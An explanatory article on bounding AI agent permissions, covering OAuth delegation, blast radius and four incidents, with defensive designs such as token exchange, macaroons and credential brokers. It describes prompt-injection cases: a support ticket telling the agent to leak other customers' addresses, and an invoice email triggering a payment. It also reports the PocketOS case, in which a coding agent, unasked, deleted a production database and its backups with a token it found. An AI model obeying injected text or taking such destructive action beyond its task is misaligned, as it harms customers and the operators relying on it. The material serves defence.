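# Limiting, reviewing and revoking AI agent access

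## What access does an AI agent hold, and what does it mean for a workflow to be compromised?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. While a chatbot produces text, an agent can also send an email, query a database, change code or pay an invoice. Each action requires permission from the system involved, which the agent proves it has with credentials such as keys, tokens and certificates. Limiting, reviewing and revoking agent access is the branch of computer security that deals with what those credentials allow an agent to do, when to reconsider whether it should have them, and how to take them back.

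Ordinary software has held credentials for decades. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, contrasts agents with conventional service accounts, which run a stable program against resources that someone chose in advance. An agent picks its tools during the task, feeds what they return into its next decision, and may hand part of the job to another agent, so nobody can list beforehand exactly what it will do. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

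The workflow is the useful unit for assessing damage. A workflow is one defined job that an agent or group of agents does, with its own inputs, tools and access. Most organisations could survive losing control of one workflow for an afternoon, but the harm is more serious if that workflow's access also opens everything else.

### From a grant to an action

Many online services handle permissions through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screen where a user approves an app's request to see their calendar. Before it, people often gave the app their password. Hardt (2012) describes the problems with this in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. The app got far more access than it needed, for as long as the password lasted. The owner could not cut off one app without cutting off all of them. A break-in at any app exposed the password and everything it protected. An organisation that gives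 several agents the same key recreates most of these problems.

Under OAuth, an employee who wants an agent to read her calendar goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agent asks for access. The employee signs in at an authorization server, which the calendar service trusts, and approves the request. The agent never handles her password. Her recorded decision is the grant, and the set of actions and resources it covers is the scope.
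2. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server, presents proof of the grant, and gets back an access token, a credential that is usually short-lived.
3. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The calendar service checks the token and, if it is valid, answers.
4. When the access token expires, the agent can use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that goes only to the authorization server, to obtain a new one.

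Revocation means withdrawing a credential or a grant before it expires. It takes some care because an agent that loses its access token but keeps a working refresh token can request a new access token.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that the agent is just a client application in this scheme. A tool connects the model to the service. It is often a thin wrapper around an existing programming interface, with a description of what it does and what inputs it takes so that a model can select it. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard in which agents connect to servers that offer tools. MCP's first design had no authentication, but its developers later added it on top of OAuth.

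MCP's authorization rules cover only the step from the agent to the MCP server. When that server calls GitHub or a sales database, it needs its own credential, and South reports that this arrangement is often custom-made. Finding out what an agent can reach therefore requires checking both the tokens the agent holds and the credentials its tool servers hold for it.

Scopes are also less specific than the tasks people give to agents. A user who types "summarise this and send the report" has a particular report and particular readers in mind. The matching OAuth scope may be something like permission to send email, which, as Surapani and colleagues note, does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Much of the later damage comes from actions that the scope permits but the user did not request.

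Delegation means that a person or agent passes some authority to another agent, as when a coordinating agent hands a search to a specialist. Attenuation means narrowing that authority at each step, so that it can never grow. For example, an agent asked to summarise documents as a subtask should not inherit the right to edit them. In practice, context is often lost along the way, and the last agent in the chain calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person who made the request or what they asked for.

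### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent may act as a user. Microsoft gives the example of a support agent that reads only the tickets its signed-in user is allowed to see. The natural limit is the user's own access, which can be very wide if the user is an administrator.

An agent can act for a user in two ways, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides for both. With impersonation, the service receives a request that looks exactly as if the user had made it. With explicit delegation, the token names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. South argues strongly for delegation, mostly because investigators cannot separate what the user did from what the agent did in her name if the log shows only her name.

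An agent may instead act under its own identity, with rights that an administrator gives to it directly. This suits jobs with no user present, such as summarising system events overnight. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, now has a special kind of account for the purpose. Microsoft advises against putting agents on regular human accounts, because security controls for human sign-ins misfire on them, and against its older application accounts, which lack a responsible sponsor and audit entries that identify agents. (Microsoft sells the replacement, though the complaints are plausible on their own.)

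One compromise can affect several agents even if each has its own identity. An Entra agent identity has no credential of its own. A parent object, the blueprint, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent identity under it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) therefore warns that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may affect all of them.

The loosest arrangement is a shared service account, a single non-human account that several agents or programs use. It is easy to set up, but the account must hold every permission that any of its users needs, and the logs show only the account, not which workflow made a request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and thus as "the unit of accountability", so workflows that share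 a principal can be held accountable only as a group.

### An example: a shop with three workflows

Suppose an online shop runs three workflows. One answers customer tickets, one handles refunds, and one compiles a weekly sales report and emails it to the managers. The ticket and refund workflows call the same customer-lookup agent, which searches the customer database and returns contact details and past orders.

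All of them, including the lookup agent, use one service credential. The shop first made it for ticket replies, when it gave access only to the ticket system and the customer database. A developer added the payment service when refunds began, and then the data warehouse and email for the reports. Each addition made sense for the new workflow, but nobody checked how it affected the old ones.

| System the credential opens | Ticket replies need it to | Refunds need it to | Weekly reports need it to |
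|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | read tickets, post replies | read refund requests | – |
| Customer database | look up a customer, through the lookup agent | look up an order, through the lookup agent | – |
| Payment service | – | issue refunds | – |
| Data warehouse | – | – | read sales figures |
| Email | – | – | send the report |

The dashes mark access that a workflow has but does not need. The ticket workflow has never issued a refund, but the payment service would accept one from it. Anyone on the internet can write a ticket, so two of the three workflows routinely read text from strangers.

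### How a workflow is compromised

A workflow is compromised when an unauthorized person can use its access or direct what it does. The attacker may have stolen a credential, misled the agent through something it read, or tampered with a tool. These need different responses, so a team that treats them all as a leaked password will handle some of them incorrectly.

Suppose a developer at the shop pastes the service credential into a public code repository. Many such credentials are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on bearer tokens, states that any party in possession of a token can use it without having to demonstrate possession of a cryptographic key. A thief can therefore query the customer database from another country without using the agent. Instructions in the agent's prompt, filters on its tools and approval screens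 for staff are all part of the workflow, so they can't stop requests that bypass it. The shop should revoke the credential, issue a new one, and search the logs of all five systems for requests that its own machines did not make.

Now suppose that no credential leaks, but a customer sends a ticket that ends with a paragraph telling the AI to look up ten other customers and include their addresses in the reply. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text it reads as an instruction. Every request comes from the shop's own server, under the correct account, for an action that the account is allowed to perform. Replacing the credential alone doesn't help, because the workflow will pick up the new one, read the same ticket again, and may well do the same thing. The team has to stop the workflow, isolate the ticket and any notes the agent stored after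 reading it, and reconsider what a workflow that reads strangers' text should be able to do. If the agent also printed the credential in its reply, the shop has a stolen credential too and must deal with both problems.

This failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

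Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. That makes it a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it on behalf of an outsider who lacks it. Hardy also thought that checking for forbidden file names would not be enough, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and the list would need changing with every new file. Teams that try to catch prompt injection by filtering for suspicious phrases face a similar problem.

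Surapani and colleagues trace the same failure through a chain of agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who is calling but has no evidence that a stranger's email prompted the call. An agent is a worse deputy than the compiler in at least one respect, because the compiler did the same thing every time, while a model's choice depends on everything in its prompt and can vary from run to run. The review therefore treats a model's output as a proposal that another component must check against the user's actual authority.

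An attacker who tampers with a tool can compromise a workflow without stealing a credential beforehand or tricking the model. Hardy mentions that anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, and that Trojan horses work this way. If an attacker slips malicious code into an update of the software library that the shop's lookup agent uses, the code runs with the agent's credential, which covers all five systems. The code can copy the credential or make requests directly, even if the model behaves as intended. A subtler attack leaves the code alone and changes the tool's description, which the model reads when it decides what to call, so it works more like prompt injection from a supplier.

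When a tool has been tampered with, the shop has to remove the bad component first and then replace every credential that component could have read. If the shop replaces a credential while the component is still running, the attacker gets the new one.

### Least privilege, and the size of the damage

The oldest answer to these problems is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The shop's lookup agent is the kind of shared mechanism they also advise designers to minimise, because each mechanism that several users depend on could let information pass between those users.

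Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. Agents are useful partly because they can work out which tools a task needs, so developers are tempted to give them a wide selection at the start. This measurably increases the blast radius, which is everything that one compromise can read, change or trigger before a new authorisation decision is needed. Written instructions do not shrink it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery copies, and argues that blast radius depends on what the agent can effectively do, which a warning in the prompt does not change. If the shop told its ticket agent never to touch payments, the agent would probably obey on most days, but its credential would still open the payment service.

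Damage also depends on the length of the exposure window, which runs from compromise until the last service stops accepting the compromised authority. For the shop, the window stays open until the slowest of five systems stops accepting it.

Permissions that were once right can also become wrong even if nobody changes the program that uses them. Hardy argued that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave it permission to write in the system directory. Similarly, the developer added payments to the shared credential without changing the code of the shop's ticket workflow, and this changed what a malicious ticket could do. A change in an agent's access or its conditions requires a new decision on that access, called a fresh review, and the shop skipped two of these reviews.

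## How does one compromised workflow reach the rest of an organisation?

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how access to one system can lead to access to many. In two of them, at the sales software company Salesloft and the security firm Aqua, the damage spread to the company's customers and users. In the third, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The fourth involved no attacker; a coding agent erased a small company's database using a credential it had found while doing another task.

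### Salesloft Drift: one vendor's tokens, hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, lets sales teams connect it to the systems where they keep their records, such as the customer database Salesforce. These connections use OAuth, so Drift had tokens for each customer that had set one up.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders used those tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew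 of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have been exposed without losing data.

The thieves got into Salesforce with tokens that proved customers had approved Drift's access, without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce. On 9 August, according to the security company Wiz, they also opened a small number of Google mailboxes that their owners had connected to Drift's email feature.

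Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that the thieves were harvesting further credentials from the customer records, including access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data warehouse. People presumably paste such keys into the records when asking for help. A company could therefore lose control of a system it had never connected to Drift.

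On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google publicly warned about the thefts six days later. A customer who read only the first notice had no reason to search its records for exposed keys. Salesforce and Salesloft also revoked Drift's tokens themselves, and Google did the same for its own service.

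No boundary separated one customer's tokens from another's, so a single break-in at Salesloft could collect the tokens of many customers at once. The tokens' permissions were also too broad, allowing anyone who held one to export far more data than a website chat is likely to need.

### Trivy: a scanner in everyone's build pipeline

Trivy is a free program, maintained by Aqua Security, that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it inside a build pipeline, the automated workflow that tests and publishes their code. If someone tampers with a tool in the pipeline, it can do the same things there whether a script or an AI agent runs it.

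In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on the code-hosting site GitHub and took a privileged access token. Robert, who followed the affair on a technical blog, writes that the Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but did not replace all of them. On 19 March the attacker took over aqua-bot, a service account belonging to Aqua, and published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that the attacker used the February token, though it was still investigating when it published *20 Days Later* (2026). Wiz also attributes the second attack to credentials that nobody had replaced after the first.

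With the aqua-bot account's broad authority, the attacker could distribute the malicious version through GitHub, Amazon's container registry and the software manager Homebrew. BoostSecurity also found that the attacker had altered 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that a pipeline uses to fetch a piece of code. When the attacker pointed existing tags at malicious code, pipelines that had requested the same trusted version for months began to run that code, even though their owners had changed nothing.

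Once inside a pipeline, the code searched the memory of the program that runs the pipeline's steps and sent the secrets it found to the attacker. A scanner has to read source code but doesn't need the keys that the pipeline later uses to publish it, and this scanner could reach both. The only count of affected users comes from a summary on the technical news site daily.dev. Of 767 public repositories that investigators analysed, 45 had run the compromised component, and five of those had directly exposed secrets such as cloud keys. The count leaves out private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a few of the foundation's open-source projects had the component in their build workflows.

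According to TechNadu, the Trivy team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, when it removed the malicious files. But Aqua Security confirmed that the attacker was back in its infrastructure on 22 March and had published some of its internal repositories. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attacker released more malicious versions that day using a separate set of stolen credentials, and defaced all 44 repositories in one of Aqua's GitHub organisations. On 24 March the campaign reached LiteLLM, a library that developers use to connect their programs to language models.

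### Binance: from a job interview to the wallets

Binance published its first full account on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. The campaign started in June, when an engineer on the wallet team installed a tampered copy of Homebrew while setting up an AI coding assistant. Binance spotted the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

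In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a recruitment platform. After several interviews, the supposed employer sent a coding test that contained malware. Greig (2026) notes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance's security software on the device failed to detect the malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two wallet engineers. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), they found a token there that could be used to deploy containers, the packages in which a company runs its applications. Nine days later they deployed their own container, with a script that could send requests to the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

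The attackers apparently never held the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentions no evidence of a leaked key. The attackers didn't need one, because the signing service signed what their container sent. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, with billions of dollars at stake rather than a billing file. The service was authorised to sign transfers, and nothing stopped a newly deployed container from requesting signatures.

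Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC on 29 October, the attackers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. Binance noticed and began to investigate, but the attackers then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued. While they had access to the signing service, the attackers had used EIP-7702, an Ethereum blockchain feature that lets an account delegate some of its rights to a program. Those delegations let money leave without passing through the normal withdrawal system that Binance had closed.

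Binance admits that it lost valuable time because it had no ready procedure for cancelling the delegations and had to devise one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose figure is higher because it is in Singapore dollars, also reports that the theft ran for nearly four hours. Binance finished revoking one wallet's delegation at 00:10 UTC on 30 October. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance has hired outside experts to check its findings, so details may still change.

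### PocketOS: a deletion with no attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account of what had happened the previous afternoon. Crane wrote that Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on, and the backups stored beside it. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

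The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, which PocketOS hadn't realised allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the error spread because Railway's tokens worked across environments, so a credential picked up during a test also gave access to production. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and Railway's programming interface deleted both without requiring confirmation.

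The agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* notes that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from disaster-recovery copies kept at another site. The agent's request had not deleted those copies.

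The agent's stated reasons are the least reliable part of this account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some scepticism because part of the story comes from the chatbot's explanation of what it did, and a model can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. Crane also has an interest in how readers divide the blame between PocketOS and its suppliers. But the boundaries were missing whatever the agent's reasons were, and a person who ran the same command by mistake would have lost the same data.

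### The four cases compared

| | Salesloft Drift | Trivy | Binance | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Salesloft's development platform | Misconfigured automation on GitHub | Malware in a fake employer's coding test | No intruder; the company's own coding agent |
| Credential held | Customers' OAuth tokens | Privileged GitHub token, then the aqua-bot account | Token that could deploy containers | Railway token that the agent found |
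| What it opened | Salesforce records, some Google mailboxes | Trivy's releases, then secrets in users' pipelines | Wallet-signing service | Live database and its backups |
| Reach or loss | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Compromised runs in 45 of 767 public repositories analysed | About $6.34 billion, with some $2.85 billion later frozen or intercepted | 30-hour outage; Railway later restored the data |
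| Compromise | March–June 2025; data theft 8–18 August | Late February 2026; malicious release 19 March | September 2026; wallet engineers 20 October; theft 29 October | 24 April 2026 |
| Detection | Salesloft's notice on 20 August | First attack disclosed 1 March; second found 19 March | 29 October | By 25 April |
| Revocation | From 20 August, as customers reconnected | Incomplete replacement from 1 March; attacker back on 22 March | 00:10 UTC on 30 October for one wallet's delegation | No date reported |

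In all three attacks, the intruders had access well before they did the main damage. At Binance, they reached the wallet engineers' systems nine days before the theft. At Aqua, the first intrusion was public 18 days before the malicious release. The final step was often very fast, so the better chance of stopping these attacks came earlier, while the intruders held the credential.

### The paths by which a compromise spreads

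The most common path is through secrets that a workflow can read, which played a part in all four cases. Trivy's users had publishing keys in their pipelines' memory. Binance's engineers had a deployment token on their systems, and PocketOS had a Railway token where a coding agent could find it. Some of Salesloft's customers had cloud keys in their sales records. A list of the systems a workflow connects to can therefore understate its blast radius, which also includes everything that the credentials it can read give access to. The online shop's customers might well paste passwords into their tickets, where the ticket agent could read them.

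An attacker can spread more directly through a credential that several workflows share. The aqua-bot account, which published releases, could also push changes to several repositories. Wiz found that the attacker used it to plant malicious workflows that stole signing keys and service credentials. The shop's service credential has the same defect on a smaller scale. Separate credentials limit the damage only if an attacker can't collect them all in one place. Each Drift customer had its own tokens, but the thieves got many of them by breaking into the vendor. Compass Security similarly warns that one blueprint's credentials could expose every Entra agent under it.

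Some credentials also let the holder create new ones. Binance's attackers used temporary access to a signing service to create delegations that kept working after the exchange had suspended withdrawals. The Drift thieves could do something similar because they took refresh tokens as well as access tokens.

The right to change what other people or systems run is easy to overlook because it does not look like access to data or money. The token at Binance could deploy containers, which sounds like a routine permission for an engineer, but it gave its holder access to whatever a container in that position could reach. Aqua-bot had no account with any of Trivy's users, yet whoever controlled it could run code in their pipelines. Anyone assessing an agent that can merge code or deploy software should probably treat it as having the permissions of everything downstream.

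Only one of the four cases involved backups under the same authority as production, but in that case PocketOS had a 30-hour outage from an error it could otherwise have undone in an afternoon. A backup that shares a credential with the original still protects against a failed disk, but not against a person or agent that holds the credential.

Finally, a compromise can spread through agents that trust one another's output, though none of the four incidents clearly demonstrates this. Surapani and colleagues illustrate it with a finance agent that pays an invoice because another agent passed on a stranger's request. The closest real parallel here is Trivy, whose users' pipelines ran whatever code a familiar version tag pointed to. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from these cases how often it does harm.

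### How much of this was due to AI?

PocketOS is the only case here in which an AI agent's own decision caused the damage. The agent chose to delete a volume, which nobody had told it to do, and chose which credential to use. Drift was an AI product, but the attackers stole tokens from the vendor and used them directly, which would have been no harder if the product had not used AI. Trivy is a conventional scanner, and its malicious release stole secrets from pipelines without needing to influence a model.

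The Binance hack is harder to classify. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers needed hardly any AI. He lists a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". He sees the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool as the new element. Segal has a commercial interest in attacks of this type because his company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls. However, his list matches the steps Binance described.

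His argument leaves open how much the internal tool mattered. News coverage of Binance's account is vague about how the tool helped the attackers reach the two engineers. The attackers may have misled a model into acting for them, or they may have used the tool's access like that of any remote administration software. In the second case, an older tool with the same permissions would have worked just as well. Binance took the tool seriously enough to rebuild it afterwards. Either way, the permission that opened the wallets belonged to a deployment token, and a company could have narrowed that permission without knowing anything about language models.

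Four published incidents can show that a path exists, but not how common it is, because they are not a representative sample. The public hears about a compromise when the loss is too large to hide, when many customers need a warning, or when a founder decides to write about it, as Crane did. Victims also supply most of the facts and have reasons to describe the attackers as sophisticated. Employees may never report some compromises, even to their own company's security team. Segal points out that an engineer who ran malware during a job interview has to admit to job hunting to report it.

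Successful containment is even less visible. Binance says it stopped 57 attempts by suspected North Korean groups in 2026. Comparing those attempts with the attack that succeeded would be useful, but Binance has described them only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell which limits on permissions, if any, helped stop them.

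## How can permissions be bounded so that damage stays inside one workflow?

In the attacks on Salesloft, Aqua and Binance, damage spread through readable secrets, shared accounts and permission to deploy code. To contain a compromise, a team has to identify all of these routes before it can close them.

### Counting what a workflow can reach

Jarmak counts an agent's network routes, and the services willing to act on its behalf, as part of its blast radius alongside its credentials. This suggests a working definition, in which a workflow's blast radius B is the union of four sets:

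B = C ∪ N ∪ S ∪ O

C is everything the workflow's credentials allow, and N is everything its network routes allow. S is everything that the secrets the workflow can read would allow. O is everything that obedient services, meaning other programs that act on the workflow's requests, would do for it. The four sets are combined as a union because an attacker needs only one route to a given effect. The sets can also expand one another, since a secret may open a system that holds more secrets. The team therefore adds whatever each discovery opens and repeats until it finds nothing new.

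Restricting one of an agent's tools often does nothing to limit damage, because the agent can do the same things with another tool. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the workspace, and examines which ones three coding agents could cause under 13 configurations. One agent, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts its file-editing tool. It could reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in its ordinary Build mode, because it still had the command line. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. These figures count the outcomes each configuration permits, not how often an agent causes them.

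Now take the online shop, and suppose it has 40,000 customers and handles 300 tickets a day. Suppose also that its server can connect to any internet address, and that the refund workflow pays whenever a reply on the ticket says that staff have approved. The ticket workflow's blast radius then contains eight kinds of effect:

- **Credentials** let it read every ticket, post replies, read any customer's record, issue refunds, read sales figures and email anyone. That makes six.
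- **Network routes** let it send data to any server on the internet, which makes seven.
- **Readable secrets** include passwords that customers have pasted into tickets, which may open accounts elsewhere. That makes eight.
- **Obedient services** add nothing new for the moment. The lookup agent would fetch any customer's record and the refund workflow would pay on a forged approval, but the credential already allows both.

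### A separate identity, and the user's own limits

The shop first gives each workflow, and the lookup agent, its own account. The refund account has access to the payment service, and the report account has access to the data warehouse and email. A thief with the ticket credential can then no longer use it to pay refunds, the payment service's log shows which workflow made each request, and the shop can cut off one workflow while the others keep running.

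Separate accounts add some overhead. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* models this overhead mathematically, with each call across a security boundary adding delay. The 2026 paper concludes that a company can put highly privileged identities behind a separate credential issuer with little loss of speed if those identities seldom interact with others. Accounts that handle refunds would probably meet this condition.

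Separate identities help little if an attacker can get all their credentials in one place, as with Entra's blueprints. Splitting a job among several agents doesn't necessarily divide the authority. Chen and colleagues found that helper agents started by Codex and OpenCode can hold the same authority as the main agent. A separate identity also doesn't stop an attacker from using a malicious ticket to misuse the ticket workflow's legitimate access.

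When an agent acts for a person, it should also be limited to the intersection of their permissions, meaning the actions that both are allowed to take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly by six national cyber agencies in May 2026, gives an example of what can happen without this limit. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access. Under the intersection rule, the deletion would fail because the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

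The agent's own permissions need a limit too. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, describes a calendar tool with full administrator access to Google Workspace. If an administrator uses that tool, the user's and the agent's permissions are both broad, so their intersection is broad too, and a prompt injection can reach email and files through the calendar tool.

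The intersection rule stops a low-privileged user from using a powerful agent's authority. It doesn't stop an injection that only does what the user is allowed to do, and it can't be applied when a job runs overnight with no user present. The customers who write the shop's tickets have no staff accounts, but the shop can treat each ticket's author as the user and let that person see only their own record.

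### Tokens that narrow as they travel

The shop still needs a way to carry that limit from the ticket workflow to the customer database. OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with less authority:

1. The ticket workflow holds a token that several services accept.
2. Before it calls the lookup agent, it sends this token to the authorization server, names the customer database as the service it wants to reach, and asks for read access only. It can attach a second token that identifies the agent doing the work.
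3. The authorization server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token for that service and scope.
4. The workflow passes on the new token and keeps the broad one.

An attacker who controls the lookup agent can't use its token at the payment service, provided the payment service checks which service the token was issued for. An attacker who controls the ticket workflow still gets the broad token. The narrowing also depends on the authorization server's policy, and a careless policy can return a token nearly as broad as the one the server received.

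Exchanging a token doesn't make OAuth's scopes any more specific. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a system can correctly record a user's limits on an email's recipient and content, then lose them by issuing a credential with a generic permission to send mail. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details of a single transaction, according to Surapani and colleagues, but it does not specify how to turn a request in ordinary language into those details.

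Macaroons take a different approach. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without asking the issuer, and from which no holder can remove them. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The issuer, which has a secret key K, creates a macaroon with an identifier and a signature:

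s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add another caveat in the same way. Removing the first caveat would require s₀, which the recipient can't calculate from s₁. The service that receives the macaroon knows K, so it can recompute the chain and test each caveat against the request.

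Suppose a program at the shop assigns tickets to the ticket agent and holds a macaroon for reading the customer database. When customer 1187 writes in, the program adds "customer = 1187" and "before 14:10" to the macaroon and passes it to the ticket agent, which gives it to the lookup agent. If the ticket contains an injected request for ten other customers' addresses, the database refuses all ten. The ticket agent could add "order status only" before passing the macaroon on, but it can't remove "customer = 1187".

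The database has to understand and enforce every caveat, and anyone who steals the original macaroon gets its wider authority. Somebody must also choose the right caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects the scope by its meaning and then enforces it with macaroons. The cryptography protects the selected limit even if it is a bad one. The shop's example therefore uses an ordinary program, which does not interpret the ticket's text, to add the customer number.

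*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the blast radius cannot grow along a chain of agents if each agent receives no more scope than the one before and the system keeps a running total of the risk budget they have used. An attacker who takes over an agent partway down the chain gets at most the scope and budget at that position. The proof depends on someone assigning each resource a sensible risk score in advance, and the limit gives little protection if the attacker takes over the first agent.

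### Brokers and network limits

An agent that can read a credential can leak it, and most agent tools still rely on credentials that would be useful to an attacker. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

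A credential broker is a separate program that holds credentials and uses them for the agent. The ticket agent sends the broker a request to post a reply. The broker checks the request, attaches the credential and forwards both. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't print it in a reply, and malicious code in the agent's process can't copy it. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the coding agent would not have found it.

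Zhou and Zhang describe two designs. MiniScope makes requests on the agent's behalf during a session without giving it a reusable credential. SUDP is stricter because the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the component that holds the credentials carries out only an operation that matches that description.

A broker prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If it carries out every request the agent makes, an attacker who controls the agent can keep making requests, as Binance's attackers used a signing service without holding its keys. A broker also collects many credentials in one place, as Salesloft did. It should run outside the agent's process, because content that subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards running inside that process, which *Agent Authenticator* lists as a separate class of failure.

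Network limits can help keep stolen data from getting out. The shop can allow the ticket workflow to connect only to the broker, the lookup agent and its language model provider. Malicious code in the workflow could then not send customer records to an attacker's server. If the shop's internal systems also accept connections only from known machines, a thief can't use a stolen credential from their own computer.

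These rules don't filter what is sent over a permitted connection. The ticket workflow has to send replies to strangers, so data can still leak through those replies.

### Backups and the power to create credentials

Some permissions can undo all the other limits. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent should let it delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. If the agent needs to know when the last backup succeeded, it can check a read-only status page. A separate group of administrators, whom the agent can't reach through its normal requests for more access, should control the backups.

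The same separation should apply to any service that creates credentials or changes permissions. An agent that can't delete a backup might still be able to assume a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that stops it, or ask an unrestricted helper to do the job. Jarmak advises following each chain of delegation to its end, because a list of the agent's tools won't show these paths.

The administrators are still a target, because an attacker who compromises their accounts gets past the separation, though a malicious ticket alone can't.

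### The ticket workflow after separation

With all of these controls in place, the shop can repeat its calculation.

| What a compromise allows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Every ticket | The open ticket |
| Post replies | On any ticket | On the open ticket |
| Read customer records | All 40,000 | The ticket author's |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No |
| Read sales figures | Yes | No |
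| Send email | To anyone | No |
| Send data to outside servers | Any address | The model supplier only |
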